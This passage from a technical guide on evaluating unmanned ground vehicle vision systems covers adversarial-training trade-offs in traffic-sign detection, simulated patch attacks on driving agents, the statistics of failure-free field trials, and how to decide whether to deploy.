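Dong and colleagues also tried their method on a Jackal, a small UGV, detecting five kinds of traffic sign. They trained one YOLOv3 detector normally and another on attacked images. The table gives average precision on unattacked test images.

| Sign | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| Park | 0.982 | 0.821 |
| Cycle | 0.986 | 0.887 |
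| Cross | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| One-way | 0.990 | 0.520 |
| Mean (mAP) | 0.988 | 0.801 |

Adversarial training improved robustness but lowered mAP by almost 19 points. The one-way sign accounts for half of that loss, while accuracy on the cross sign barely fell. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on how often the robot encounters one-way signs and what happens if it misses one.

In the underwater case, adversarial training lowered mAP by only about 6 points, from 0.917 to 0.854, and Dong and colleagues report that it improved robustness. They warn that the Jackal's larger loss of accuracy could make it less reliable overall. They describe reliability loosely as accuracy on new images multiplied by robustness around those images. With invented robustness scores of 0.80 before adversarial training and 0.95 after it, the product for the Jackal would fall from 0.79 to 0.76.

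The Jackal case is evidence that a more robust detector can be a worse choice for a vehicle. But it used traffic signs, and the robustness tests made small changes to image files, so it does not show how the robot would perform around a printed patch or a log in the grass.

### Work since the 2021 model

Pai describes the method of Dong and colleagues as bottom-up because it starts from a trained model and its data, while his own starts from a safety target for the whole system. A developer could use Pai's method to set a limit for the detector, then use Dong and colleagues' method to estimate whether the detector meets it.

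Other researchers have worked on the local robustness step. *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (2024) introduces an exact binomial test and warns that approximate methods may overlook critical failures and overestimate robustness. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) is a guide to measuring how often small changes cause errors, rather than whether any change can.

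*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), which covers vehicles and robots that steer by camera, cites the 2021 model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier version of it but assesses large language models instead. No published study appears to have used the 2021 model to estimate how often an off-road vehicle would fail under attack.

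### Attacks on complete driving agents

Even a wrong output at the decisive moment may not change where the vehicle goes. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, published in November 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University attacked three driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. Each agent combines a neural network with the rules and controllers that turn its output into steering, throttle and brake commands. The agents came from a public driving competition, and the researchers did not change their code.

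The attacker knew the weights of each agent's camera model but not the rest of its software. To build the patches, the researchers drove each agent through the chosen place several times and recorded its camera images. They then optimised a patch to make the model stop the car or steer it wrongly, and placed the patch in the simulated scene.

| Attack | Agent | Effect on the model | Effect on the car |
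|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | TCP, NEAT, Rails | Wrong output | Stopped and did not finish the route |
| Steer out of lane or past a turn | TCP | Wrong steering angle | Stayed on course |
| Steer past a turn | NEAT | Weaker right turn | Made the turn |
| Steer, with TCP's own rules switched off | TCP | Wrong steering angle | Left its lane |
| Steer, with NEAT's own rules switched off | NEAT | Weaker right turn | Made the turn |

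TCP and NEAT compare the model's chosen path with the direction of the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. For TCP, this rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town. NEAT stayed on course even without its rules, and the researchers think its controller was probably responsible.

The cars had no similar safeguard against being made to stop. A GPS rule can detect that a car is pointing the wrong way, but cars have many good reasons to stop, so a rule that overruled every unexpected stop would be dangerous. The patches still had to suit the simulator's lighting and colour. With TCP, a patch optimised to allow for them stopped the car in all three trials, but random noise and a patch optimised without allowing for them did not.

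The study tested the attacks at only two places in one simulated town. The researchers also turned off lighting effects on the patches, which removed one of the main difficulties of using a printed pattern outdoors. The study is therefore better evidence of how driving software can block or pass on a model's error than of how often the attacks would work outdoors.

A UGV may lack the protection that kept TCP on course. DARPA's RACER software works without GPS. An off-road vehicle also often has to leave the direct line to go around a tree, and a rule strict enough to block a steering attack might block that detour too. A UGV tester should record the model's output, the planned path and the final commands in every run, then repeat some runs in simulation with each protective rule switched off. If the vehicle is safe only because of a rule that relies on GPS, the tester should also test it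 with GPS jammed.

### What a trial without failures can establish

If a vehicle's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 299, this chance is just under 5 per cent. About 300 encounters without failure therefore support a failure rate below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent at the same confidence level takes about 3,000.

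A failure rate of 1 per cent per encounter may still be too high, because it means an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure on a run with 20 encounters. The limit should therefore be based on the number of vehicles the army can accept losing, converted to a rate per encounter.

The test can also reject a vehicle that meets the limit. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 encounters without failing. A test that allows one failure would pass such a vehicle more often, but it takes 473 encounters to support the same 1 per cent limit. The tester has to choose the number of encounters and allowed failures beforehand, because adding encounters after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

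The result applies only to the conditions sampled. If 270 of the 300 encounters took place on open ground and 30 in scrub, the failure rate in scrub could still be almost 10 per cent. Three hundred summer encounters provide no direct evidence about snow. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that reliability tests for hardware assume a random or nearly random sample of products. A vision test has one model and many image conditions, so the tester would have to sample the conditions at random rather than drive wherever access is easy.

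Tests support even narrower conclusions about attacks. A tester can at least try to sample the forest tracks a vehicle will use, but there is no known population of future attacks to sample from. Three hundred encounters with one printed patch support a claim only about that patch in the conditions tested. If the supplier retrains the model, the tester has to start counting encounters from zero again, unless there is good reason to think the old results still apply.

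### Deciding whether to deploy

The decision should rest on the upper confidence limit on failures per encounter for each type of terrain and each attack in the threat model. The evidence should come from matched field trials (see "Testing physical patterns in the field"). Any defence on the vehicle should also have passed the acceptance tests in "Choosing a defence and checking that it works".

Lower speed can make up for some weaknesses. At 4 metres per second, the forest supply vehicle must react by the time it is 8 metres from a log. At 2 metres per second, with the same delay, braking and margin, it can wait until it is 4 metres away. If it first detects the log at 12 metres, the slower speed also gives it about 40 frames instead of 10 before it must react. Slowing down therefore helps if a patch stops working at close range, but not if the patch hides the log throughout the approach.

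A human check is useful only if the operator sees the problem in time. To guard against missed obstacles, the operator has to watch the route as well as the reported detections. The trial has to measure how often operators notice a hazard and how quickly they respond.

The table assumes a limit of 1 per cent per encounter. Different restrictions can apply to different parts of a route.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Example |
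|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The upper limit is below 1% in all terrain on the route, both without an attack and under each attack in the threat model | The vehicle has no failures in 300 independent encounters for each combination of terrain and attack |
| Restrict terrain or speed | The vehicle meets the limit only in some terrain or at a lower speed, and the restriction is enforceable | It passes on open tracks at 4 metres per second but in scrub only at 2, so the software slows it down there |
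| Require a human check | The vehicle does not meet the limit alone but does with an operator, in a trial with realistic workload and radio delays | A pattern causes false stops, and the operator inspects the track before allowing the vehicle to continue |
| Withhold | The vehicle exceeds the limit in terrain it must cross and no tested restriction or human check corrects this, or the evidence is too weak to tell | An adaptive attack causes 41 failures in 150 approaches, or the supplier offers only a drop in mAP |
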